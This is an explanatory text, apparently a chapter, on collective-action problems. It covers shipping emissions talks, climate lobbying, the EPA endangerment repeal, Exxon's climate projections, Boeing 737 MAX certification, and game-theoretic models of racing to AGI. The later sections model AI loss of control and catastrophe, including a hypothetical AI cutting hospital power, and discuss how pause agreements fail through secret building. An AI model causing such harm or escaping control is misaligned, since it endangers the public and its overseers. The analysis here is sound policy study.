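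Few governments seem to have been hoping that others would clean up shipping for them. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries backed the core of the design and that a handful blocked it. Saudi Arabia wants to let shipowners invest in emission-cutting projects instead of paying a fee. Much of the industry wants some global rule because it fears a patchwork of regional ones. Before the meeting, 107 shipping organisations asked governments for a workable global rule, though not all of them wanted this one. An unnamed maritime source quoted in The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet* (2026) said that the industry doubted whether the IMO could manage such large sums.

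Negotiators have since reopened the fuel targets and the pricing system. In *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026), Schuler thinks members are increasingly unlikely to adopt the original text. A weaker version would start more gradually and raise less money for vulnerable countries. Members would have to approve it in April 2027 and adopt it that October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* (2026). Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, has threatened to go to the International Court of Justice instead.

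Even if IMO members adopt a text in 2027, ships might not have to meet the fuel standard until 2030, as WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports. Large ships last about 25 years, so an owner who orders an oil-burning ship during the delay may still be running it after 2050, the year by which the members have promised to bring the sector's emissions to net zero.

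## Case histories of lobbying, withheld knowledge and delegated inspection

At treaty talks, governments can only promise what their legislatures will pass. In June 2009, less than six months before the Copenhagen climate conference, the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey climate bill by 219 votes to 212. It would have cut American emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 per cent below by 2050. Its main tool was cap and trade, in which the government issues a limited number of emission permits that companies buy and sell. Senate Democrats gave up on the bill in the summer of 2010, while still a few votes short.

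### Lobbying over the climate bill

Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent more than $700 million on lobbying over the bill, about 14 per cent of all US lobbying expenditure in 2009 and 2010. The total doesn't show what the money achieved, because companies lobbied on both sides. Some of the biggest spenders, including General Electric and the Californian utility PG&E, stood to gain from the bill.

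Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated what each company had at stake without relying on its public statements. They combined share prices with prices from a prediction market in which people bet on whether the bill would become law (Gabbatiss 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). Suppose a contract pays $1 if the bill passes. If its price rises from 40 to 50 cents, traders think the bill is 10 percentage points more likely to pass. If a company's shares typically fall by 0.5 per cent when this happens, after allowing for movements in the rest of the market, certain passage would cost its shareholders about 5 per cent. Meng and Rode compared these estimates with official lobbying records and found that companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying, whether they expected to gain or lose.

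Meng and Rode estimated how the spending affected the bill's chances, using a model in which each company lobbies for its own benefit. Companies expected to lose from the bill, among them Marathon Oil, Ford, Walmart and Boeing, spent about as much as those expected to gain but had more influence. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* reports that lobbying reduced the bill's chances from 55 to 42 per cent. Meng and Rode put the bill's worldwide benefit at $467 billion, so they valued the lost 13 percentage points at about $60 billion.

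The 13-point estimate is much less certain than the link between stakes and spending. The 55 per cent figure comes from the model, because nobody has observed a Congress without lobbyists. The estimate also assumes that prediction-market prices accurately reflected the bill's chances. It covers only recorded lobbying by publicly traded companies, which leaves out advertising, campaign donations and privately owned companies such as Koch Industries, a large oil refiner. The conclusion that lobbying reduced the bill's chances is safer than any exact figure for the size of the effect.

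Meng and Rode couldn't determine why opponents' lobbying had more effect per dollar. They suggested that those who stand to lose from a policy may organise better, know more about its consequences, or lobby on related issues at the same time. Senate rules may also have contributed, since supporters needed 60 of the 100 senators to force a vote and opponents needed only 41 to prevent one.

Even if the estimate is correct, lobbying raised the bill's chance of failure only from 45 to 58 per cent, so other causes account for more than three-quarters of the 58 per cent. Meng mentions the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which left Democrats without their sixtieth vote; President Obama's decision to put health care first; and the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. Unemployment was also close to 10 per cent.

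Voters' dislike of costs probably mattered too. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost the average household about $175 a year by 2020, but costs varied widely between households. *From a cultural to a distributive issue*, a review of research on climate politics, reports that car owners and rural residents are more likely to oppose carbon taxes. In October 2010 Joe Manchin, a Democrat running for the Senate in West Virginia, broadcast an advertisement in which he shot a copy of the bill with a rifle, and he won the election. A senator from a coal state who opposed the bill may have served both coal companies and most of his voters, and a company with thousands of employees in his state would have found him easy to persuade.

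Meng and Rode proposed giving more free permits to the companies that would otherwise fight a bill like Waxman-Markey. That bill already gave away about 85 per cent of its permits at the start, so the proposal would have meant giving more of those to likely opponents. But the government can't raise money for households from permits it gives away. Schwander and Fischer cite experiments in which people objected less to carbon taxes that returned the revenue to them, so using free permits to win over companies may reduce support among some voters.

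### The finding that one president made and another repealed

After the Senate gave up, Obama had to rely on existing law. The EPA had formally concluded in December 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Under the Clean Air Act, this "endangerment finding" obliged the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles, and it later supported limits on power stations. Because none of this required sixty votes in the Senate, a later president could undo it without them too.

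Donald Trump's first administration weakened several of the rules but left the endangerment finding alone. His second announced in March 2025 that it would seek to repeal the finding, and the EPA proposed the repeal in August and completed it on 12 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The agency also abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles from the 2012 model year onwards. Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* notes that the February rule left fuel-economy standards and the limits on power stations in place. But on 14 September the EPA repealed most of the 2024 limits on power stations, according to Danish, Fleming and Schultz (2026) in *EPA Rollback Puts Power Plant GHG Rules In Flux*.

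The EPA argued mainly that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorise vehicle standards meant to address global climate change, but it also argued that such standards would be futile. The futility argument resembles a free rider's reasoning, because it treats a contribution as worthless when other countries' emissions outweigh it. In the ten-country example, a country gains 1 from each unit it abates even if the other nine do nothing. A small effect on the world's temperature doesn't settle whether that gain is worth the cost, since almost every source of emissions is small compared with the total.

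Honest doubt about the science is a weak explanation for the repeal. The EPA's proposal drew on a draft report by five researchers critical of mainstream climate science. States, cities and environmental groups challenging the repeal allege that the EPA dropped the report from the final rule and replaced it with a new analysis the public had not seen. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal, quotes their motion. If their account is right, the EPA changed its evidence about futility but kept its conclusion. The EPA could still be sincere about its legal argument, which doesn't depend on how much the planet will warm.

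It is also hard to call the repeal regulatory capture, because the EPA did what an elected president wanted, and he had campaigned against his predecessor's climate rules. Roughly seven in ten Americans tell pollsters that they support regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, but few choose a president on that basis. If there was a principal-agent failure, it was between voters and the president rather than between the president and the EPA.

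On 5 October 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the repeal of the endangerment finding while a group of young people challenge it (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). In July, Menton had suspected the court of moving slowly enough for a new administration to reverse course again in 2029 (*Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). Whatever the court intends, a carmaker designing an engine for 2031 has to guess who will be president. A power station may operate through ten presidential elections, so its owners have reason to give less weight to any rule that depends on who wins.

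### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

Legislators and voters learn about some dangers from the companies that cause them. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the warming that Exxon's scientists projected with what later happened. The researchers started with more than 100 documents and journal articles that Exxon's scientists and managers had written between 1977 and 2014 (Fortune, 2023). They took the temperature projections from 12 documents, seven of them memos (Harvard Magazine, *Documenting Climate Change Deception*, 2023).

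The researchers checked whether each projection was consistent with later temperatures and gave it a "skill score", which compares the projection's error with that of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. If the world warms by 0.20°C a decade and a scientist projected 0.15°C, the error is a quarter of the no-warming forecast's error, so the score is 75 per cent.

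The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) reports that between 63 and 83 per cent of Exxon's projections were consistent with later temperatures. The projections modelled by the company's own scientists scored 72 per cent on average, and the best scored 99 per cent. Those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. That comparison is a little unfair to Hansen, because he presented three emissions scenarios and didn't expect all three to happen. When the researchers corrected for differences between forecast and actual carbon dioxide levels, his best score rose to 81 per cent and Exxon's average rose to 75. The results support the claim that Exxon's projections were as good as those of academic and government scientists, but they are weak evidence that Exxon's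 were better.

In public, the company exaggerated the uncertainty, criticised climate models and suggested that nobody could say when human-caused warming would be measurable. Its own scientists had predicted that date accurately and had correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age. Supran and Oreskes had already measured this contrast in a 2017 study of 187 documents. About 80 per cent of the internal documents, and a similar share of the journal articles, acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Of the company's opinion-style newspaper advertisements, 12 per cent acknowledged this and 81 per cent expressed doubt. However, many of the advertisements came from Mobil, while most of the early research was Exxon's, and the two were separate companies until they merged in 1999.

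University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* reports the company's reply that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. The study partly supports this, since Exxon's projections resembled other scientists'. But the reply doesn't help explain the advertisements. If the company's understanding had kept pace, it should have become more confident during the 1990s, as other scientists did.

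A better defence of the company's early statements is that it was honestly uncertain. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. An Exxon manager reading the company's best projection in 1985 couldn't know that it would score 99 per cent, and could reasonably have called the science unsettled. This defence is weaker for later statements. Supran says the company kept stressing doubt until at least the early 2010s, by which time it could have compared thirty years of temperatures with its own forecasts.

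It is less clear that Exxon withheld anything the government needed. Its scientists published some of their projections in journals, and Congress could ask Hansen. Exxon had no monopoly on climate science, whereas a plant's managers may be the only people who know that its valves are corroded. Exxon's advertisements may have done more damage than any withholding by exaggerating real uncertainty, much as fishing interests press for the optimistic end of a range of estimates. Neither study measured how much the advertisements changed opinions or votes.

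The case also doesn't clearly show that ExxonMobil's managers failed the shareholders they worked for. In 2019 a New York judge ruled that the state had not proved that the company misled investors about the cost of future climate rules. If spreading doubt delayed those rules, shareholders probably gained. The harm to everyone else was an externality, so closer supervision by shareholders wouldn't have prevented it.

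Lawsuits might make oil companies pay for climate damage. Boulder, Colorado, is suing ExxonMobil and another oil company, Suncor, over the local costs of climate change, and the US Supreme Court scheduled arguments for October 2026 on whether such suits can proceed. The Trump administration has argued that they can't, because regulating greenhouse gases is the EPA's job. *Trump's EPA Rollback May Complicate Its Own Supreme Court Climate Strategy* (2026) reports that this argument became harder to make once the EPA had stopped much of that regulation.

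### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

In principle, aircraft inspectors work for the public. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). On both flights, a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

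The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. For decades it mostly appointed these employees itself and dealt with them directly. In 2009 it gave Boeing a broader authorisation, under which the company chose and managed them. Boeing wrote a plan for showing that each part of a design met the rules, and the FAA decided whether to review the results itself or leave that to Boeing's representatives. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 plans. An office of around 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

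These representatives were even less independent than the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who worked for firms with other clients. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

A report by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed the crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). JURIST lists production pressure and "conflicted" representatives among the report's main themes.

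The best illustration of the conflict is from 2012, when a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to recognise and correct an MCAS error and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test result but didn't tell the agency, and the rules didn't require them to. Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from older 737s.

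The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, reported in 2020 and 2021 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing system. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about these changes, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The inspector general found that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an old design.

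Some of this was honest error. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react within a few seconds, and many engineers seem to have believed they would. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only Boeing employee charged with deceiving the FAA. But Boeing had admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots deceived the agency about MCAS, and had agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Honest error also hardly explains why the FAA never heard about the simulator test.

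Lack of staff also played a part. The inspector general found that FAA engineers struggled to combine their own certification work with overseeing Boeing, and a larger staff might have noticed how MCAS had changed. But neither delegation nor a shortage of engineers explains the FAA's decision after the first crash. By its own estimate, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months after that estimate.

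There is some evidence of capture within the FAA. Several of its specialists thought the MAX's rudder cables needed better protection from engine debris, but FAA managers sided with Boeing against them. This evidence falls short of the standard Carpenter proposed, because the managers may have sincerely judged that the extra protection wasn't worth its cost.

A committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the system was sound and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft wouldn't have made it safer. In the nine years before the Lion Air crash, manufacturers' employees did most of the certification work, and accidents on large US airlines killed only one passenger. That record suggests delegated inspection has some value. It may work well when the regulator and the company both understand the technology, and badly when only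 the company knows what has changed.

### What Congress changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots behave before delegating work on critical systems to it. The agency also approves each company employee who acts on its behalf. These employees can contact the FAA directly, and the FAA can fine company supervisors who interfere with them.

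These changes address the silence of 2012 fairly directly, but Boeing still pays the representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish representatives through their pay or their place in the layoff order. Congress could have required manufacturers to pay into a central fund that employed the inspectors, as in the Gujarat experiment. That would have weakened Boeing's hold over them, but the FAA would have had to find people who knew the aircraft as well as Boeing's engineers do.

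Congress also softened a law that barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Two versions of the MAX still awaiting approval lacked such a system, and Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if all versions worked alike. Days before the deadline, Congress exempted both on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

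In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The failure was in the factory, so stricter review of the design wouldn't have prevented it. The FAA limited production of the MAX and sent more inspectors to the plant. In 2019 it had already stopped letting Boeing's employees give final approval to each finished MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume these approvals, alternating weeks with the FAA, and said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching the production line.

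## Formal models of competition to build advanced AI

Companies and governments that want powerful AI can try to build it first or take longer to make it safe. Researchers have modelled this choice since at least 2013, usually as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people can. No such race has finished, so nobody can check the models against an outcome. They are useful mainly for finding out which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

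### Trading safety for a head start

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model that others have since extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

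A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se on average. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

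The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, which means the most capable team's advantage over the least capable equals the advantage a team gains by dropping all precautions.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
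| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but it can make it safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows where it stands in the race also knows when it would gain from cutting corners. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that when states learn they are far apart, they compete less, but when they learn they are close, they cut safety drastically. On balance, making capabilities public was less risky than leaving each state to know only its own, except where a small lead makes a state much more likely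 to win.

All these results assume that safety work slows development. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident. But it argues that companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to prevent catastrophes. A bank will stop buying an AI system that keeps losing its money, but customers can't compare products by how often they have caused a catastrophe.

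### When safer technology makes a race riskier

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, added time to the problem. Two states move through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the top level can deploy safely and win. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's payoff by e.

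In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state uses it, and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version carries a 22 per cent risk, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. The chance that the race ends in disaster is then about 4 per cent.

Now suppose researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version to 16 per cent. Both states deploy it immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Even if the researchers cut the risk to 5 per cent, the overall chance would be slightly higher than when the technology was at its most dangerous.

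This is risk compensation, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. But if states are already using the most powerful version, which is more likely when enmity is high, making it safer reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until they amount to a large improvement, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states prefer it. This advice is hard to follow because a researcher would need to know roughly where the tipping point lies, and the model's 17 to 20 per cent depends on parameters that nobody has measured. Stafford and colleagues also describe their draft as preliminary.

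In their model, a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. A state that is far behind gives up. A state that is slightly behind and hates to lose may gamble on a crude version of the technology that it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at lower risk, so it becomes more careful. When there is less enmity between the rivals, the pattern reverses, because the state that is behind waits and the danger begins only once it has caught up.

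Both results hold even if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. States in the race can therefore take excessive risks even when they bear all the damage from their own accidents, because one state's victory still harms the loser.

### More firms and a race that nobody gains from

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

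A simpler example shows how this can happen. A firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's spending on speed. If it is first, the chance of disaster equals the fraction of its resources it spent on speed. Success is worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 100, including any that dropped out.

| Number of firms | Spending on speed, and chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff to a firm that drops out |
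|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −25 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 | −31 |

A firm's extra speed adds to the danger only if that firm wins. With ten firms, each expects to win a tenth of the time, so it has less reason to take precautions. Three is the critical number of firms in this example. With four, all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that dropped out would still face a 25 per cent chance of disaster and would lose its chance at the prize. Dziuda says in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm in this position may as well take part and hope to win.

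A government would not necessarily make such a race safer by limiting firms' computing power or money. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer. A likely reason is that firms which expect to benefit from AGI are impatient for it, and become less impatient once they are making quick progress anyway.

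Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a case for both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. They also find that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to move cautiously, and that a cautious public AI project could have the same effect. An AI company that asks for regulation may thus be acting in its own interest, since a rule that binds everyone relieves it of the pressure to keep up. The model doesn't include politics, however, and two or three very rich companies would be well placed to influence the government that was supposed to restrain them.

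### Why a bigger catastrophe may not slow the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse possible disaster won't make racers more careful if it would hit them all equally. In the model, two players are close to deploying AGI. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. Success gives the leader a prize V and the follower nothing, while failure inflicts a loss of D on each.

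The leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Let π be 0.8, I be 10, D be 1,000 and V be 200. The leader expects to lose 50, but the follower expects to lose 200, so both want to lead. If D doubles, the leader expects to lose 250 and the follower 400, so leading is still better by 150. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which both want to lead even though the leader expects a loss. In the example, the region runs from 12.5, above which leading is better than following, to 262.5, above which the leader expects to gain from deployment. A larger D widens the region.

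The danger can even make the players move faster if each thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose each believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Being first then also reduces the chance of losing 1,000 by ten percentage points, which is worth another 100. This gain would be larger for players who fear a catastrophe more, giving them a stronger reason to hurry.

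Tan infers that a limited disaster, such as an AI system cutting off power to hospitals, would not stop the race. It might convince players that D is larger than they had thought, but D doesn't affect their choice. This treats the accident only as news about how bad a failure would be. An accident could also show that failure is more likely. In the example, though, the players would have to lower their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.05 before leading lost its advantage. Tan accepts that an accident could matter if it led governments to change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to do that:

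- A developer could put up a large deposit and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. To make the developer wait until deployment was worthwhile for both players together, the deposit would have to be 2D, which Tan concedes nobody could pay if D is the cost of global ruin.
- The winner could promise the loser part of the prize, an arrangement known as a windfall clause. In the example, the loser's share would have to be about 49 per cent.

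The argument's weak point is its assumption that each player must be either first or second and can't count on the other to hold back too. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than the leader's −50. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the fear of destruction restrains it. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, but he agrees that the leader could wait if reliable monitoring showed that a rival was years from being able to deploy.

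### The pause game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, examines what happens if both players can choose to hold back. It argues against people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who claimed in 2024 that each side would be too tempted to break an agreement.

In its game, two players each decide whether to build a superhuman AI or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one builds, it keeps control of the AI with probability 1 − q and gains W, while the other loses W. With probability q it loses control, and both players lose D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

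A player whose rival is pausing expects (1 − q)W − qD from building. This is less than 0, and a mutual pause is therefore stable, if

q > W/(W + D).

The cutoff is 10 per cent if D is nine times W, 1 per cent if D is 99 times W, and 50 per cent if the two are equal. The table shows the payoffs when W is 100 and D is 900.

| Chance of losing control | Both pause | Build alone | Pause alone | Both build |
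|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 50 | −140 | −45 |
| 20% | 0 | −100 | −260 | −180 |

At 5 per cent this is a prisoner's dilemma and a pause needs enforcement, whereas at 20 per cent it is an assurance game and trust is enough. Even at 20 per cent, a player who expects the other to build does better by building too, since −180 is better than −260. Tan's race is this outcome, in which both build, so his model differs from the essay mostly in what each player should expect from its rival.

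According to Tan's summary, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, similarly found that cooperation can be stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who thinks superhuman AI would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to risk great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They too conclude that the problem is one of trust. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing is in a country's own interest.

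The essay reports that the heads of Anthropic and xAI have both put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more, which would meet the condition if D is more than nine times W. A reader objected that W might be as large as D. Someone who believes AI could cure ageing, for instance, may see building it quickly as a matter of life and death. This could matter a great deal if an elderly head of state or company makes the decision, because their W and D may be quite different from the public's.

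W and −W also cancel out, so in the essay's game a safe AI creates no net benefit. If a safe AI instead made both countries richer, both might prefer racing to pausing when q is low, and there would be no collective-action problem for a treaty to solve.

### How a pause could fail

Developers may disagree about the risk, q. One who puts it at 5 per cent expects to gain 50 by building alone, even if the rival puts it at 20 per cent and would prefer to pause. A pause can therefore fail if even one developer is too optimistic. Suppose the true risk is above the cutoff, but each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging it to be below. The chance that nobody makes this mistake is 81 per cent with two developers and 35 per cent with ten.

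Overconfidence has the same effect. If each player thinks its own AI carries an 8 per cent risk and its rival's carries 20 per cent, each expects to gain 20 by building alone. The two could therefore fail to agree on a pause even though each considers the other's project reckless.

Secret building is the other obvious threat to a pause. With W at 100, D at 900 and q at 20 per cent, a player should keep pausing as long as the probability p that the rival is cheating is below 56 per cent. If q is only 12 per cent, just above the cutoff, the limit falls to 19 per cent. Imperfect inspections can therefore be enough if both sides regard the danger as large, but they need to be more reliable if the danger only just justifies a pause.

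The essay correctly notes that how bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect the cutoff, but it does affect how strongly a player can suspect its rival of building and still have reason to pause. If the loss is 300 instead of 100, a player facing a 20 per cent risk should stop pausing once p reaches 38 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the pause game, they would accept that risk only if they thought the rival was likely to build.

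Monitoring can also backfire near the end of a race. Tan expects monitoring to calm both sides while neither can yet build the system, but a lagging country that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

A pause is much harder to sustain when the possible disaster is limited. If the builder would lose only a quarter as much from an accident as it stands to gain, the cutoff rises to 80 per cent. Two governments that both feared extinction might keep to a pause without penalties, but a treaty to prevent AI-enabled fraud or a regional power cut would probably need penalties.

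### Which AI problems are races

Many problems in AI governance are not races. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) summarises a review by De Neufville and Seth Baum that sorts the problems by whether individual and collective interests conflict, what kind of good is at stake, and whether success depends on one party or many. Companies that want a common technical platform mostly want the same thing and only have to agree on which one to use, while companies racing to AGI want a prize that only one of them can have.

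In safety research, a published method for making AI systems more reliable is a public good. One team's success may be enough, as with deflecting an asteroid, so each team may wait for another to do the work. Preventing the release of a catastrophic system depends instead on the least careful developer, much as eradicating smallpox depended on the country with the weakest control program.

Suppliers can refuse to sell advanced chips. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China in 2022 to slow Chinese weapons development. Governments could also supply chips only to developers that accept inspection.

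De Neufville and Baum considered government regulation, private markets and self-organised communities as remedies, and concluded that none would work for every problem. Their criteria suggest, for example, that a trade association could settle a technical standard but would have little influence over a company that expected to win a race outright.

### How the AI race differs from climate change

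Aschenbrenner cited the record of climate treaties as support for his pessimism about AI treaties, because he thought climate treaties should have succeeded much more easily. They are easier in some respects. A country that cuts its emissions loses money, but it doesn't expect a rival to dominate it as a result. Inspectors can also count power stations more easily than they can find a secret AI project.

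A country that burns coal suffers only a small part of the damage, whereas a player in the pause game that loses control of its AI suffers the full damage D, as everyone else does. If the danger is big enough, restraint can therefore be in a country's own interest. This reason for restraint disappears for AI harms that fall mainly on other people, such as fraud or lost jobs, which look much more like pollution.

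An agreement on AGI might involve only two governments and a handful of companies, which would make it easier to reach and monitor than a climate agreement among nearly 200 governments. But it wouldn't be more robust, because a pause in development works only if every capable developer complies. If one developer breaks the pause, everyone faces the whole risk, whereas a country that stops cutting its emissions undoes only part of what the others have achieved. The number of capable developers may also grow, since a ten-year pause would give other countries time to become capable of breaking it.

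Warming builds up over decades, so governments can watch one another, revise their targets and punish a country that cheats. Most race models instead end with a single event, after which the winner dominates or everyone suffers a disaster. Threats to retaliate after that event can't deter cheating. A penalty, such as cutting off the supply of chips, would have to take effect while the AI was still in development, and somebody would have to detect the breach early enough to impose it.

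## The record of AI companies' voluntary restraint

AI companies have published safety promises since 2023, and some slowed down during 2026, so we can compare the theory of free riding with what they did. If companies free-ride on one another, we would expect them to take precautions that benefit them overall, promise more only if their rivals do too, and do less on their own than they would accept as a rule for everyone. A company that gave up a large advantage for safety and got nothing in return would be evidence against the theory.

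### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, with narrow exceptions.

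Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now commits itself to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations:

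- It has a significant lead. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone.
- Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when delaying would hurt the company most. Anthropic has in effect promised to be a conditional cooperator, and a single careless rival can release it from the promise. By July 2026 it had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

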